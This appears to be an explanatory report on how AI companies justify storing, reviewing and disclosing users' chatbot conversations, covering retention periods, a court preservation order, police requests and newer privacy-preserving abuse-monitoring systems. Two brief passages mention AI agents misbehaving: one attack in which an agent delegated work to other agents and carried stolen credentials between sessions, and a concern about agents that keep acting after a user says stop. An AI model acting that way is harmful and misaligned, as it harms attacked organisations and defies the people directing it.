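# How AI companies justify logging and keeping user chats to detect abuse

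## What the companies keep, for how long, and who may read it

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google store users' conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Staff and contractors read some of these conversations, courts and police can demand others, and on rare occasions a company voluntarily reports a user to the police. The companies defend the practice largely as a way to catch abuse. Someone who uses a chatbot to write malware or plan an attack leaves evidence in the prompts, which the company could not review if it had deleted them immediately. The same records contain the medical worries, legal troubles and trade secrets of people who have done nothing wrong. Each company therefore publishes a retention period, the time it keeps a conversation before deleting it, but reserves exceptions.

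### Storing, training, reading and disclosing

A company can store a chat on its servers, train a model on it, have a person read it, or disclose it to an outsider such as a court. These are separate actions, so switching off training does not by itself delete the chat, though a user may well assume that it does.

ChatGPT's temporary chats stay out of the user's history unless the user saves them. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat FAQ*, the company does not train on such a chat while it remains temporary, but may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Google's equivalent is to turn off Gemini's Keep Activity setting, which stops the company from training on future chats and from showing them to reviewers to improve its products. Google still keeps each chat for 72 hours and, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, may use it, with help from human reviewers, to "protect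 Google, our users, and the public".

Anthropic changed its consumer terms in 2025 so that it trains on chats unless the user objects. Wheeler (2025) pointed out in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* that the company may still process some content after a user objects. Under an earlier version of the terms, Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2025), since replaced, the company could train its internal safety models on flagged chats whether or not the user had agreed to training. A chat is flagged when a report or a classifier (an automated system that scores text for signs of a given kind of harm) marks it for closer examination.

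Deletion has limits too. Deleting a ChatGPT chat does not delete files the user has saved separately from it. Anthropic excludes deleted chats from future training but cannot remove them from models it has already trained. If a Gemini user with Keep Activity off sends feedback, such as a rating, Google still collects up to the last 24 hours of that user's chats along with it, and may keep what it reviews for three years.

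*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, a 2026 commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, distinguishes a promise not to train on data from a promise not to have it, since attackers can steal any data stored on a server and courts can demand it. The commentary adds that a company may still use software to scan chats that its employees cannot see.

### Periods by type of account

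The rules depend on how a person accesses the model. A consumer plan is a free or paid personal account, such as ChatGPT Plus, Claude Pro or the Gemini app. Businesses and developers can also send requests from their own software through an interface called the API. Business accounts such as ChatGPT Enterprise give employees a chat window, but the employer sets how long chats are kept. Unless the employer sets a limit, Anthropic keeps data from its Enterprise plans indefinitely, according to its *Custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans*.

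Since March 2023, OpenAI has not trained on API customers' data unless they opt in. By default, it keeps an abuse monitoring log for up to 30 days, which may include prompts, responses and classifier results. Some API features store data separately because they need it to work, and they can keep it longer. For example, a conversation that a developer saves through the Conversations feature stays until the developer deletes it.

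Anthropic's ordinary API default is less clear, because the company has changed its description in one place but not in others. *API and data retention*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation, now states that conversation content is "not retained by default", except for Covered Models, which Anthropic considers capable enough to require 30-day retention. Yet *How long do you store my organization’s data?* still describes automatic deletion within 30 days, and *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*, which mentions models released as late as August 2026, still calls 30 days "standard data retention". The developer documentation also refers readers to the commercial policy for standard periods. A customer without a special agreement would be prudent to assume 30 days.

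OpenAI and Anthropic both offer approved business customers an agreement called zero data retention (ZDR). Under it, the company does not store prompts and responses after processing them, with stated exceptions.

The table gives the retention periods in force in December 2026. The consumer figures come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's notice. The Covered Model figure comes from Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

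| Service | Data | Retention period |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, consumer plans | Saved or archived chat | Until the user deletes it |
| | Deleted chat | Up to 30 days after deletion |
| | Temporary chat | Up to 30 days |
| Claude, consumer plans | Saved chat | Until the user deletes it |
| | Deleted chat | Up to 30 days after deletion |
| | Data kept for model training | Up to 5 years |
| | Flagged chat | Up to 2 years |
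| | Classifier scores of a flagged chat | Up to 7 years |
| | Feedback and the data attached to it | 5 years |
| Gemini app | Saved chat | 18 months by default; 3 months, 36 months or no limit if the user so chooses |
| | Temporary chat, or any chat with Keep Activity off | 72 hours |
| | Chat seen by human reviewers | Up to 3 years |
| OpenAI API | Abuse monitoring log | Up to 30 days |
| Anthropic API | Prompts and responses, ordinary models | None by default, or up to 30 days (Anthropic's pages differ) |
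| | Prompts and responses, Covered Models | At least 30 days |
| | Flagged prompts and responses | Up to 2 years |

### The stated grounds

All three companies say in broad terms that they keep data to detect abuse. OpenAI says its API logs are necessary to enforce its usage policies and "mitigate harmful uses of AI". Anthropic reserves the right to keep chats as needed to combat violations of its policy. The companies also cite product improvement, which covers training and much of the human review at Google. They also keep data to obey the law and to protect other people. For example, OpenAI may keep an API log past 30 days where this is reasonably necessary to protect "any third party from harm".

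Google also stores chats for reasons that have little to do with misuse. Gemini uses the last 24 hours of a chat as context for its next answer. Google says the 72-hour copy protects users and the public, and its example is a system failure, which is a fair reason to keep a backup for three days.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, requires a company to have at least one of six legal bases for each use of personal data. One is consent. Another is "legitimate interests", which applies only if the company has a genuine and lawful interest, the processing is necessary for that interest, and the person's own interests and rights do not outweigh it. The person may object, and the company must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue.

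In its chatbot notice, Google relies on its contract with the user to answer prompts, on legal obligation to respond to valid government demands, and on consent for a few features such as voice matching. For abuse detection, it relies on the legitimate interests of Google, its users and the public, giving examples such as updating safety classifiers and reviewing interactions flagged as problematic. It also relies on legitimate interests to improve models on users' chats. European users therefore never have to agree to either use, and their protection comes from the tests of necessity and balance. Few people would deny that a company has a legitimate interest in stopping fraud, but whether it needs to keep a given chat for 72 hours or three years to do so is a separate question, and the answer can differ for each period in the table.

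### What lengthens the periods

Most of the figures above describe the normal case. OpenAI deletes a ChatGPT conversation within 30 days of the user's request unless it must keep it longer for "security or legal obligations", and it sets no maximum period for that exception. It also keeps chats that it has already de-identified and separated from the account. Google keeps some data longer for security and to prevent fraud and abuse, without a stated limit.

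If Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as violating its usage policy, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven. This applies to consumers and businesses alike, including businesses with a ZDR agreement. Publishing these figures makes Anthropic easier to hold to account on this point than its two competitors. Under Anthropic's wording, the automated flag starts the two years, so a novelist's harmless scene that a classifier misjudges could stay on file as long as a real attempt at a crime. Anthropic also keeps a general right to hold data longer where the law requires it or enforcement makes it necessary. For Covered Models, a safety investigation can extend the 30 days.

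Under section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code, an online provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit organisation whose CyberTipline passes reports to the police. The provider must also preserve the reported content for a year. The statute does not require providers to search for this material, so scanning is a company's choice. OpenAI scans images and files that customers submit through the main API features. If the classifier detects a possible match, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review, even for a customer with zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 CyberTipline reports for January to June 2026.

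### The New York Times preservation order

A legal hold is a duty to preserve data for a court case or investigation, and it overrides the normal deletion date. The largest one to affect chatbot users so far arose from The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, filed in December 2023. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output data that it would otherwise have deleted.

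The order covered users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and API customers without ZDR. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* reported that OpenAI had been preserving deleted and temporary chats since the middle of that month, which angered users who had believed the chats were erased. ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, the version for universities, were exempt. The court clarified at a hearing on 27 May that the order excluded Enterprise data. ZDR customers were also exempt, because OpenAI had no stored text of theirs to preserve.

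In OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), Brad Lightcap, then the company's chief operating officer, called the demand "sweeping and unnecessary". OpenAI argued that the publishers were only speculating that they might find something useful, that indefinite storage broke its promises to users, and that the request was far too broad. It asked Wang to reconsider and appealed to the district judge. The publishers replied that OpenAI was destroying evidence. They argued that people who use ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall have a particular reason to delete the chat afterwards, so the surviving chats would understate the infringement. That is a sound reason to preserve some deleted chats, but a weaker one for preserving nearly all of them indefinitely.

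OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. It continued to hold limited user data dating from April to September 2025, excluding conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. In October 2025 OpenAI said that only a small, audited legal and security team could access this data, and that it was not giving the data to the newspaper "at this time".

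In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that nearly all of them had nothing to do with the case. The publishers answered that they needed the logs to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles, and that users' privacy was safe because OpenAI would remove the identifying details itself and a protective order would restrict access. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The sample ran from December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order existed, so those users' chats were exposed because of OpenAI's ordinary storage.

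### Government requests

Police and other agencies can also ask for stored data. OpenAI divides their requests into three types. Non-content requests, such as subpoenas, are for names, email addresses or payment details. Content requests, such as search warrants, are for the text and files themselves. Emergency requests involve a danger of death or serious physical injury, and OpenAI decides whether disclosure is necessary to prevent it.

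| Type of request | Received, July–December 2025 | Led to disclosure | Accounts affected | Received, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content | 224 | 146 | 307 | 620 |
| Content | 75 | 62 | 84 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 1 | 28 |

Requests of all three types combined rose from 309 to 794 between the two half-years. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed content in 62 of 75 cases, as one would expect with warrants, but in only one of ten emergencies. These figures exclude US national security demands, which the law lets OpenAI report only as a range (0 to 249 for that half-year). The figures are small compared with the 126,597 CyberTipline reports of early 2026, and they also exclude any case in which OpenAI contacted the police on its own initiative.

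## Thirty-day logs and zero retention for business customers

Banks, hospitals and law firms must keep their clients' information confidential, and many of them cannot leave even a 30-day copy of their data on an AI company's servers. To win their business, OpenAI and Anthropic have had to explain why they need stored text and whether they could manage without holding it themselves.

### OpenAI's default log

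By default, OpenAI may store the prompts that customers send through its API, the model's responses, and classifiers' scores for signs of misuse in its abuse monitoring log. This applies to almost every API feature. Exceptions include audio transcription and the moderation tool that developers use to check text for harmful content.

OpenAI does not specify in its developer documentation who may open a default log, or what must happen before they can. It offers special arrangements that rule out human review, which implies that people can read default logs. OpenAI deletes these logs within 30 days unless an exception applies, such as the court's preservation order in 2025.

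OpenAI may keep a second copy outside the log. The Responses API, one of the main ways to use OpenAI's models, also saves each response for at least 30 days by default, as part of the service. A customer who wants OpenAI to keep nothing has to deal with both copies.

### Modified Abuse Monitoring and zero data retention

OpenAI offers approved customers two ways to keep their prompts and responses out of the abuse log. With Modified Abuse Monitoring, developers can still use features that save conversations. Zero Data Retention (ZDR) overrides developers' own storage settings, so if one asks the Responses API to store a response, OpenAI ignores the instruction.

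Some data stays on OpenAI's servers even under ZDR. ZDR does not cover uploaded files, fine-tuning jobs (which train a model further on the customer's examples) or large batches of requests, all of which need storage. OpenAI may also hold encrypted intermediate results of the model's computation for up to 24 hours to speed up repeated prompts. ZDR excludes "customer content" from the abuse log, but OpenAI describes classifier scores as metadata derived from that content, so its wording would allow it to keep the scores.

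A customer that wants either arrangement must also accept additional requirements and take responsibility for its own users' compliance with OpenAI's policies. Customers generally need one of these arrangements if they want OpenAI to store their data outside the United States.

Automated checks continue under zero data retention (ZDR), including the image scans for child sexual abuse material. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), its existing safety systems for ZDR customers evaluate each interaction individually. Without a log, the company can't go back and review earlier interactions.

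### Misuse spread over many requests

The main argument for keeping logs is that some misuse can be detected only by comparing many requests. Suppose an attacker words a forbidden request in 300 different ways, and each version has a 1% chance of getting past a filter. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A system without logs treats each attempt as if it were the first, but one with logs could suspend the account after 20 attempts, which would reduce the attacker's chance of success to about 18%.

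These numbers are invented, and real attempts are not independent. Reworded requests are similar, so a filter that catches one may catch most of them, but an attacker can also learn from each refusal. The reasoning still applies to any filter that sometimes fails.

However, it does not show that anyone needs to keep the prompts. A running count of each account's blocked requests would stop this attacker without storing any text.

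Text matters more when no single request looks harmful. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quoted an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A filter might block neither question, so the count would stay at zero. A system needs the text, or a fairly detailed summary of it, to connect the two questions. A security consultant with a legitimate contract might ask the same questions, so someone also has to find out who is asking and why.

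*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one such attack, which Anthropic documented in its September threat report and which targeted roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A single session would have shown only a fragment of the operation. But Pogorelec's account does not establish that Anthropic needed stored logs to catch it. Anthropic might have found the operation through an alert on one request or a tip from a victim, and then used the logs to work out its extent, which is also a good use for logs but is different from detection.

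The two companies also don't explain, in their descriptions of their rules, why they need to store data for 30 days rather than ten.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic's 30-day rule for Covered Models took effect on 9 June 2026. The first such models were Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners can use, and Claude Fable 5, which is the same underlying model with more safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology. The rule applied on every platform, including the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* noted that it overrode existing zero-retention agreements. Customers could keep those terms only on other models.

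Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies retention by arguing that checking requests one at a time may miss patterns of abuse. Its examples are repeated rewording of a blocked prompt, state-sponsored espionage and data extortion. It also says that no Anthropic employee can read the data by default. If an automated system flags something, a small set of approved reviewers may open it, and a log that they cannot alter records each access. This is far more specific than OpenAI's description of its default log, although customers still have to trust Anthropic's classifiers to flag the right things.

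Many businesses still declined to use Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of AI reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on the model because doing so would have exposed its private questions. Mentat's *Zero, with an asterisk*, an article on a little-known website, reported that Microsoft told its own employees the day after the launch not to use Fable 5 for work, even though it resells the model. That report calls for more caution, and Microsoft may have had other reasons.

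In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic had predicted that the rule would be unpopular and might damage its business, especially if competitors did not follow. It nevertheless called the rule "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". Anthropic probably believes this argument, since it was willing to risk losing sales for data it says it will not train on. Even so, the rule could be broader than the danger requires.

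Competitors did not follow. On 19 August OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for detecting misuse across requests without OpenAI staff seeing the content. Without naming Anthropic, OpenAI said that some recent models had required customers to let the provider retain sensitive content, and that this conflicted with many organisations' security obligations. But it shared Anthropic's concern about the danger, writing that serious risks may become visible only across several interactions, including when an agent keeps acting after the user has told it to stop.

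On 1 September Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. It had developed EFS with more than 100 customers, including large banks. Anthropic said many of these customers understood the value of retention but found it difficult to use models that required it. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with zero retention.

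The title of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates this retreat. The 30-day rule remains the default for Covered Models, and Anthropic offers the temporary exemption mainly for customers' own internal applications. The exemption now includes Fable 5.2. Anthropic's real-time classifiers still check exempt customers' traffic, and the company may withdraw the exemption.

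The exemption weakens the claim that 30-day retention is essential for everyone, since Anthropic has let some businesses use these models for months without it. Presumably it considers a known company whose own employees use the model less risky than a product open to strangers. If so, a rule that distinguished between customers from the start might have avoided much of the dispute.

### How the two newer systems work

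Suppose an intruder steals a bank employee's credentials and uses the bank's Claude account to prepare an attack. Under EFS, the bank can store the prompts and responses in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Automated systems scan a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyber weapons. If they find a suspicious pattern, they create an alert, which Anthropic calls a Safety Case, that contains no prompts or responses. The bank's security team collects the alert and looks up the transcripts in the bank's storage. The team then reports back to Anthropic, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*.

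With Private Safety Processing, the text can likewise stay with the bank while software examines related requests together. The bank receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity, which it may use to decide whether to act against the account. If the bank thinks the alert is wrong, it can send OpenAI the relevant text as part of an appeal.

| | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
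|---|---|---|
| Where the content sits | On infrastructure the customer controls, or encrypted on OpenAI's servers | In the customer's own cloud account, if the customer chooses this |
| Who holds the keys | The customer | The customer, if it chooses this |
| What reads the content | OpenAI's automated systems | Automated systems run by Anthropic, or by Amazon or Google on some of their services |
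| What signal leaves | Category and severity go to OpenAI, the full alert to the customer | A Safety Case without prompts or responses goes to the customer |
| Who reviews a flag | The customer, which may share content with OpenAI | The customer's security team, which reports back to Anthropic |

In both systems, the provider's software can still read the text, because it has to decrypt the data to scan it, wherever the data is stored. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that neither company has addressed whether a court could demand logs stored on a customer's servers in a lawsuit against the AI company.

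Private Safety Processing does not always mean zero retention either. OpenAI also has an arrangement called Private Retention, under which it keeps encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages and excludes them from human review unless the law requires it. OpenAI can impose this on a ZDR customer by giving written notice that a particular model no longer qualifies for ZDR. Anthropic made the same kind of exception in June, but OpenAI's applies to specific customers and restricts human review of the logs.

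### Release and outside checks

Anthropic opened EFS to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November 2026, according to Abdullahi. Pogorelec reported that it works on Anthropic's, Amazon's and Google's platforms, with support for Microsoft's still to come.

OpenAI had promised to begin releasing Private Safety Processing and publish a technical white paper in September. Its developer documentation now lists the system as an option for ZDR customers, who must set up their own storage to use it. The documentation also cites an appendix of the white paper, so the paper evidently exists.

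Neither company had published an independent audit when *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* appeared, before either release. OpenAI's documentation and Pogorelec's report on the EFS beta don't mention a later one. Customers can control and log access to their own storage, but that does not tell them what the provider's software does with the text once it has unlocked it.

Tetali, who leads a team at OpenAI that builds privacy-preserving infrastructure, argued in the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption and remote attestation can give stronger guarantees than a written policy alone. Remote attestation is a cryptographic proof of which program a server is running, so a customer could use it to check that the program reading its data is one an auditor has approved. Tetali listed software updates among the unsolved difficulties. An update could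 change what the program sends out, so someone would have to examine each new version.

### What the provider loses

In presenting EFS, Anthropic still argued that detection requires storing data "for a meaningful period of time", but it no longer insisted on storing the data itself. Both companies now let customers hold the text themselves while automated systems look for patterns in it. If the systems work as described, a provider does not need its own readable logs just to notice a suspicious series of requests from one customer.

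Attacks that involve several customers are harder to detect. An attacker could use products from five different companies that all run on the same model. A central log could make it easier to link those accounts, but if each company keeps its logs in separate storage under separate keys, the monitoring software may be unable to compare the text. OpenAI and Anthropic both cite misuse across accounts as a reason for monitoring, but they do not explain in their announcements whether the new systems can link accounts that belong to different customers.

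The provider's staff also can no longer judge flagged cases themselves. Anthropic acknowledges that human reviewers add value by confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms. A bank's own team may do this better than Anthropic's could, since it knows what its employees are working on and has a strong reason to catch an intruder. But if the customer itself is the culprit, or has no one with time to read alerts, its review is worth little. OpenAI would then have only a category and a severity rating to use in deciding whether to close the account.

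Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, made a related point about OpenAI's preview in *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), published by the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS. He thought zero retention moves the work of investigation to the customer but doesn't remove it. He considered the design feasible and expected verification to be the hard part.

EFS also makes it harder for Anthropic to learn from its classifiers' mistakes. Neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can review the conversations, and the data is not used to train classifiers, Pogorelec reported. If a classifier keeps mistaking a bank's routine security tests for attacks, Anthropic depends on the bank to report the errors. Anthropic may learn nothing from an attack that the classifier misses altogether.

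Under a provision called Safety Retention, OpenAI may withdraw zero retention for a given model from a specific customer if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It must first notify the customer in writing. It may then keep whatever its classifiers flag as a potential violation and have people read it. This power is much narrower than keeping everyone's requests for 30 days, but the advance notice gives a guilty customer time to stop or go elsewhere.

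## Keeping consumer chats for model training and human review

People with personal accounts cannot get the zero-retention agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic offer to businesses. Their settings mostly control whether a company may train on their chats. This choice can also affect how long the company keeps the chats, since it can't train on text it has already deleted. Anthropic keeps chats for five years if the user allows training and 30 days if not.

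### Anthropic's change of August 2025

Until 2025 Anthropic did not train Claude on consumer chats unless the user had explicitly agreed. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic users face a new choice*, it told users it would delete their prompts and responses from its back-end systems within 30 days, unless the law required it to keep them longer or the content had been flagged. On 28 August 2025 it announced that it would train on chats and coding sessions unless the user opted out. The new terms covered Claude Free, Pro and Max, including the programming tool Claude Code when used through those accounts. They did not apply to business, government, education or API customers.

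Existing users saw a pop-up with the training setting already switched on. MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025) reported that they had until 28 September to decide, but Anthropic moved the deadline to 8 October. After that, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. New users choose when they sign up, and anyone can change the setting later.

If a user allows training, Anthropic may keep new and resumed chats for up to five years. For users who refuse, Anthropic promised in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) to continue the "existing 30-day data retention period", which starts only when the user deletes a chat.

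Deleting a chat keeps it out of future training, but not out of a training run already in progress. Switching the setting off has the same effect on all of the user's earlier chats. Anthropic now describes the five-year copy as "de-identified", which its October 2025 wording did not. According to *How do you use personal data in model training?*, Anthropic removes the link between a chat and the user's ID, such as an email address, before using the chat for training. But it presumably keeps some way of matching each copy to the original chat, because it has to exclude the right copy when a user deletes a chat.

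The current policy still lets Anthropic train its safety models on flagged chats, whatever the user's training setting. Clicking the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button also lets the company store the entire conversation, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026). Anthropic does not use incognito chats to improve Claude, even if the user has allowed training.

### The case for five years

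Anthropic said the data would make future models better at coding, analysis and reasoning. It said the data would also strengthen safeguards against "scams and abuse" by helping classifiers detect harmful content more accurately and flag fewer harmless conversations.

Anthropic gave two reasons for the length of the retention period. The first, reported in heise's *Opt-out required* (2025), was that models released in 2025 had begun development 18 to 24 months earlier, and that consistent data over a longer time should make their behaviour more stable and predictable. The second was that the longer period "helps us improve our classifiers", as quoted in Business Insider's *Anthropic will start training its AI on your chats*.

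The development cycle is a good reason to keep chats for longer than 30 days, since Anthropic would otherwise lose them long before it finished a model. But five years is two and a half times the longest cycle it mentioned, so it must want to use the same chats for two or three generations of models. Reusing them could make it easier to find the cause of a new fault, which is hard when both the data and the training method change between models, but this is mainly an argument about building a better product.

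Monitoring for abuse cannot explain the five-year retention period. Someone planning a fraud can freely refuse training and delete each chat afterwards. Anthropic then deletes the text within 30 days unless a classifier has flagged the chat. It would be unlikely to let users choose this if it thought 30 days was too short to catch abusers. When Anthropic introduced its 30-day rule for its strongest models in June 2026, it left consumer plans unchanged because it already kept consumer chats for safety purposes, according to its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*. It did not require users who had refused training to accept a longer period.

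Anthropic's best reply is that building a classifier requires older examples. Flagged chats, which it keeps for two years anyway, mostly contain misuse that its classifiers already recognise. If its investigators discover a new type of romance scam in 2027, in which every message looks innocent, the chats that could be used to train a classifier to detect it may be unflagged ones from 2025 and 2026. Ordinary chats also provide the harmless examples needed to avoid false alarms, but any recent month would supply plenty of those. And scammers have an obvious reason to refuse to let their chats be used for training, so the five-year collection probably contains too few of their chats.

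Anthropic could test this reply by training the same classifier on one month of chats and on a year of them, then comparing how much misuse each version misses in newer chats and how many harmless chats it wrongly flags. It could also publish how often old, unflagged chats have helped it identify a new kind of abuse. It has only collected chats on these terms since August 2025, so the benefit of keeping them for five years is still only predicted. Its announcement included no results for shorter periods either.

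### The consent screen

Anthropic's consent pop-up had a large black "Accept" button and a much smaller switch, already turned on, that allowed training on users' chats. The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* (2025) called this a dark pattern, a design that manipulates people into a choice. It argued that the screen violated European privacy law, which does not accept a pre-ticked box as valid consent.

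That objection depends on consent being Anthropic's legal basis. Wheeler noted that the revised policy cites a "legitimate interest" in ensuring that AI has a positive impact on society. If Anthropic relies on this interest for training, the tests of necessity and balance decide whether the training is lawful, rather than the rule about pre-ticked boxes.

Anthropic says users are "always in control of this setting". This is partly fair, since it asked every existing user, whereas OpenAI has trained on ChatGPT conversations by default from the start and leaves users to find the switch. But someone who clicked "Accept" to get back to work may have agreed to five years of storage without noticing. Anthropic could show how much the design mattered by publishing the share of users who left the switch on, alongside the result of a trial in which the switch was off by default.

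Christakis (2026) compared five chatbots in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* and recommended that the retention period should not depend on whether a user allows training. This goes a little too far, since training requires keeping the text for some time. But Anthropic could ask about training and retention separately, for instance by offering to train on a chat within a year and then delete it.

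### Training by default at six companies

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examines the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Stanford researchers started with each company's main policy as of May 2025, followed its links, and opened accounts to find the documents that each chatbot shows its users. They classified the contents of 28 documents by hand, using categories based mainly on California's consumer privacy law, and a second team member reviewed each person's work. They took account of Anthropic's August announcement before publication.

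They concluded that all six companies appear to train on consumer chats by default. The evidence for Amazon was weaker, because its written policies did not mention AI training and the researchers had to rely on a notice in its chatbot. They also found that:

- Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept at least some chats indefinitely.
- Four of the six appeared to train on children's chats, although Google did so only if teenagers opted in.
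- Only Microsoft described removing specific personal details, such as names and phone numbers, from chats before training.
- Companies typically excluded business customers' data from training by default.

The researchers recommended that companies train only on the chats of users who opt in, because most people never change a default. They criticised OpenAI for labelling its switch "Improve the model for everyone", which they considered an appeal to guilt.

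The study covers only what companies disclose, so it cannot establish what they do with chats. It is also inconsistent about Google. The authors write that Google offers no clear way to opt out of training, but their summary table lists one. Users can opt out by switching off Keep Activity, though doing so has other drawbacks.

Policies have since changed. Gemini users can now choose to keep their chats without a time limit, an option the researchers did not list. In July 2026 Google said it would train by default on photos and other material people upload through its search engine, according to Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026). The central finding still held in February 2026, when Christakis found that all five chatbots in his comparison, including Grok and the Chinese service DeepSeek, trained on consumer chats by default.

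### A Gemini chat from prompt to reviewer

Suppose a woman asks Gemini in December 2026 to help her write to her employer about an illness. If her Keep Activity setting is on, Google saves the chat in her account and deletes it automatically after 18 months, in June 2028, unless she has chosen another period. Until then, Google may use the chat to improve its services, including to train models. Google does not explain in its Gemini privacy notice why it chose 18 months. King and colleagues noted that Google adopted the same default for search records in 2020, so it may have carried the number over.

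Google selects some chats for human review but doesn't explain in the notice how many or how it chooses them. Reviewers, who include trained contractors, judge whether Gemini's responses were poor, inaccurate or harmful and write better ones to train the models. Using people for this is sensible because a model may not detect its own mistakes. Reviewers also read chats to keep Gemini safe and to deal with violations of Google's terms.

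To protect users' privacy, Google disconnects each chat from the user's account before sending it to contractors. The contractor would not receive the woman's account details, but her letter might still contain her name, employer and diagnosis. Google also keeps related data with reviewed chats, such as language, device type and location. It stores the location only as an area with at least 1,000 users, which gives little protection if only one of them has the illness and job described in the letter.

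King and colleagues doubted that chats can be fully anonymised, because the remaining details may identify the user. They cited a Business Insider investigation in which contractors reviewing chats for Meta said they routinely saw identifying information. The reporters identified at least one person from the chats they received. That case does not show that Google's reviewers see as much identifying information, but disconnecting a chat from an account does not remove a name typed in it.

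Google tells users not to enter confidential information they would not want a reviewer to see. In *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, Christakis praised Gemini as the only one of five chatbots to display such a warning prominently. He added that warnings alone risk shifting responsibility to users while the product still encourages them to confide.

If the woman deletes her chat in January 2027, Google may still keep a copy that contractors have already reviewed. It can keep that copy for up to three years, possibly until the end of 2029. Google says this is because the copy is no longer connected to her account. Disconnecting it protects her from the contractor but also prevents her from deleting what the contractor saw. Google could probably avoid this by storing a random reference number in her account that matches the copy. That would make the copy easier to trace back to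 her, but many people would accept that risk in return for being able to delete the chat. The missing link also doesn't explain why Google needs the copy for three years, only why it doesn't delete it on request.

Google handles other data more cautiously. It does not use voice recordings or video from Gemini's live conversations to improve its services unless the user agrees, although it uses the transcripts if Keep Activity is on. Google (2026) also promises customers of Workspace, its office software for organisations, that nobody outside their organisation will review their content or use it to train generative models without permission. Google can evidently offer Gemini without reading chats by default to improve its products.

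If the woman had turned Keep Activity off or used a temporary chat, Google would have kept the conversation for only 72 hours, though people could still have read it for safety reasons. Google does not make clear whether it keeps chats reviewed this way for three years, but its general rule for reviewed chats has no exception for them.

Users who switch Keep Activity off also give up saved chats and some connected services, such as Gmail and other Workspace apps. Christakis criticised this trade-off, and it seems unnecessary, since Claude users can refuse training and still keep their history.

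### 72 hours and 30 days

Google's 72-hour period starts with the conversation and is a tenth as long as Anthropic's 30-day period, which starts when the user deletes the conversation. Google's practical reasons, such as giving Gemini context and recovering from a system failure, support a short period, but not 72 hours in particular. Google applies the same period to Workspace customers who switch off their chat history, and for them it mentions only providing the service and processing feedback. Google therefore probably based the 72 hours on what it needs to run the service, not on an estimate of how long it takes to detect abuse.

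In its consumer retention policy, Anthropic does not justify the 30-day limit on storing prompts and outputs. An earlier version of the policy, *How long do you store personal data?*, set limits of 90 days for prompts and outputs and ten years for feedback. Anthropic later cut these to 30 days and five years but kept the limit for classifier scores at seven years.

If the companies need stored text to detect misuse spread over many requests, 72 hours is a very short time to keep it. Someone who works on an attack for a month could switch off Keep Activity, and Google would never have more than three days of their chats unless it had set some aside for security reasons. Either Google accepts that risk, or it can detect such misuse with much less text than Anthropic keeps. Both companies could help settle this by publishing the age of the chats their investigators needed. If nearly all were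 less than a week old, Anthropic would find it hard to defend keeping chats for 30 days.

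## Reporting threats against others to the police

When reviewers find a chat that describes a plan to hurt someone, the company may report the user to the police on its own initiative, which is called a law enforcement referral. A judge must approve a warrant, but a referral starts with the company's own judgement of what the user meant. Critics have attacked OpenAI both for making referrals and for failing to make them.

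### The statement of August 2025

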